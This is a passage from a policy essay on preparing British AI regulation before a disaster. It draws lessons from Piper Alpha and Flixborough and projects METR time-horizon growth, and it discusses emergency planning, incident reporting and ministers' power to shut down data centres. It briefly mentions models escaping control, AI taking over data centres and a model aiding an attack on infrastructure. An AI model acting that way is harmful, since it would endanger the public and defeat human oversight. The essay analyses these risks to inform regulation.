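An international agreement is harder still to reach. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents. Fallout had crossed borders and clearly came from one reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft treaties that both sides in the Cold War could trust. Three Mile Island, which did little damage abroad, led to no treaty. AI has no equivalent agency, its harms can be hard to trace, and the two leading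 countries are rivals.

But these are a few famous cases, and Britain does not need a treaty to make companies report incidents. Governments can also do some of the diplomatic work early. Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank, suggests negotiating treaties before a crisis and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until countries decide to bring the treaties into force. Existing bodies could prepare without a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a shock caused by AI.

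### Concern without a catastrophe

Some campaigners think that concern about AI will grow enough to prompt regulation without a disaster. They point out that many more people worry about the technology than a few years ago, and that job losses could turn voters against it even if no model escaped control. They also think disasters like Piper Alpha are a poor guide to how politicians will behave, because ministers could postpone offshore safety reform without endangering themselves, whereas they would die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. On this view, politicians who understood the risk would treat it like a possible war.

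Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded a bomb, and they responded by racing to build one. Campaigners sometimes cite nuclear weapons because the danger was understood so early, but fear of what a rival might do with AI could also lead governments to race to develop it.

Britain's laws on embryo research and self-driving cars are better evidence that Parliament can act without a disaster. But some of the people who would need licences under those laws wanted them. Frontier AI developers have less to gain from a similar law, so public concern would probably have to become strong enough to decide votes before Parliament passed one.

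### Fifty-two months at the current pace

Ministers made the offshore safety case regulations about 52 months after the Piper Alpha fire. METR, which tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 14 times in 52 months.

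The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which an earlier METR analysis, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put at around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Interval | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ladbroke Grove to the revised railway regulations | 15 | 18-fold | 4-fold |
| Piper Alpha to the offshore regulations | 52 | 22,000-fold | 170-fold |
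| Flixborough to the chemical site regulations | 126 | 34 billion-fold | 260,000-fold |

An oil platform in 1992 worked in much the same way as one in 1988, so Cullen's lessons still applied when they became law. An AI law that also took four years would apply to models many generations newer than the one that caused the disaster. A list of required tests could be useless by then. A duty to keep a safety case current would last better, because the developer would have to update the argument for each new model.

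The arithmetic supports flexible law, and a shorter time between a decision and its effect, more strongly than it supports acting early. A detailed law that Parliament began writing today would go out of date just as fast.

The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks by November 2026. Multiplying that by 22,000 gives about 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work for one person. This calculation is not a forecast, because METR has no tasks of that length and no skilled people who could complete them for comparison.

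Small errors in the doubling time also compound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But a change of up to 10 per cent either way would put growth over 52 months between about 9,000-fold and 68,000-fold. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, although none had appeared by November. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, which could speed up progress, but considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will hinder this.

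The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure danger directly either. The acceleration that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* identifies is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single doubling in task length could also make a model dangerous, if it allowed the model to complete an attack it had previously failed to finish.

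### Preparing the law before the event

The British cases suggest a middle course. The government could draft a law, choose a regulator and plan an inquiry before a disaster, so that ministers could act quickly once there was political support for a law. Comparing Flixborough and Piper Alpha is the natural way to test whether such preparation speeds up action, because ministers wanted to act after both disasters but took more than twice as long after Flixborough.

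Soon after Flixborough, ministers had the legal power to license chemical plants, but officials had no experience of assessing hazard surveys. By the time Cullen reported on Piper Alpha, the Health and Safety Executive had years of experience with chemical safety reports. That experience seems to have mattered more than the legal power.

Officials should therefore start assessing AI safety cases before any law requires them. Developers could submit cases for real models voluntarily, and the AI Security Institute could record which ones it would have rejected and why. Mistakes would do much less harm at this stage than once a company's right to release a model depended on the decision. The government would also need to choose the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute has described one option, in which ministers hold interim powers while Parliament takes longer to create a new body.

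An inquiry also needs preparation. Cullen's report came out 28 months after the Piper Alpha fire, and ministers took another 24 to make the regulations. A permanent investigator, like the one the railways gained after Ladbroke Grove, could begin work the day after an AI disaster. It could also order the developer to preserve the model and its records, which would otherwise be easy to delete or overwrite. But even with an instant inquiry, the 24 months ministers took after Piper Alpha would allow between six and seven doublings at METR's latest rate. The 15 months after Ladbroke Grove, when HSE was already assessing railway safety cases, are a better target.

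Two disasters cannot prove that preparation made the difference, because they differed in other ways too. Piper Alpha killed six times as many people as Flixborough, and offshore safety law did not have to wait for a European directive. Preparation can also focus on the wrong problem. The football Bill prepared before Hillsborough dealt mainly with hooliganism, and a draft AI law could be just as misdirected if nobody revised it as models changed. Ministers might also use a draft as an excuse not to pass the law.

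### Emergency plans for AI

Several countries have started planning for an AI emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later Chinese guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and cover every stage from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules still concentrate on harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers want developers to commit in advance to specific precautions for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

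Europe's code of practice already includes something similar. Developers who follow it must describe at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed it. That gives a regulator time to prepare. These developers must also report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure within two days.

Britain's Cabinet Office has said that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. To respond, officials need to hear about an incident in time. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) suggests linking reports to a kind of safety case. Before deploying a model, a developer would write a "national security case", and would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering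 anything that weakened one of its claims. If the developer had claimed that a model could not help a novice attack a power station, a novice's partial success with the model's help would count as an incident even if the power supply was not interrupted.

The definition is good because it would cover near misses without listing every possible accident. But it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were still in testing and a developer would write its safety case only before deployment. A British version would need to cover testing too.

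Reporting would not allow ministers to stop anything. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the MP Alex Sobel told the Commons that Britain could not "pull the plug" if AI took over its data centres. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records that he had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give ministers that power as a last resort. That power would be most useful against a model running in Britain. Turning off a British data centre would not stop a copy running in Virginia, and could cut off hospitals or banks that relied on the same computers.

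Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their programme because a government could use them against its opponents or to punish a company it disliked. A British law could reduce that risk by making each emergency order expire within days unless Parliament renewed it. The public could also debate the powers in advance. During the Cold War Britain had a "War Book", a plan for moving the country to a war footing, and in April 2026 the head of the armed forces confirmed that the government was writing a new one. In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason accepts that the details must stay secret but argues that the public should discuss the principles before an emergency.
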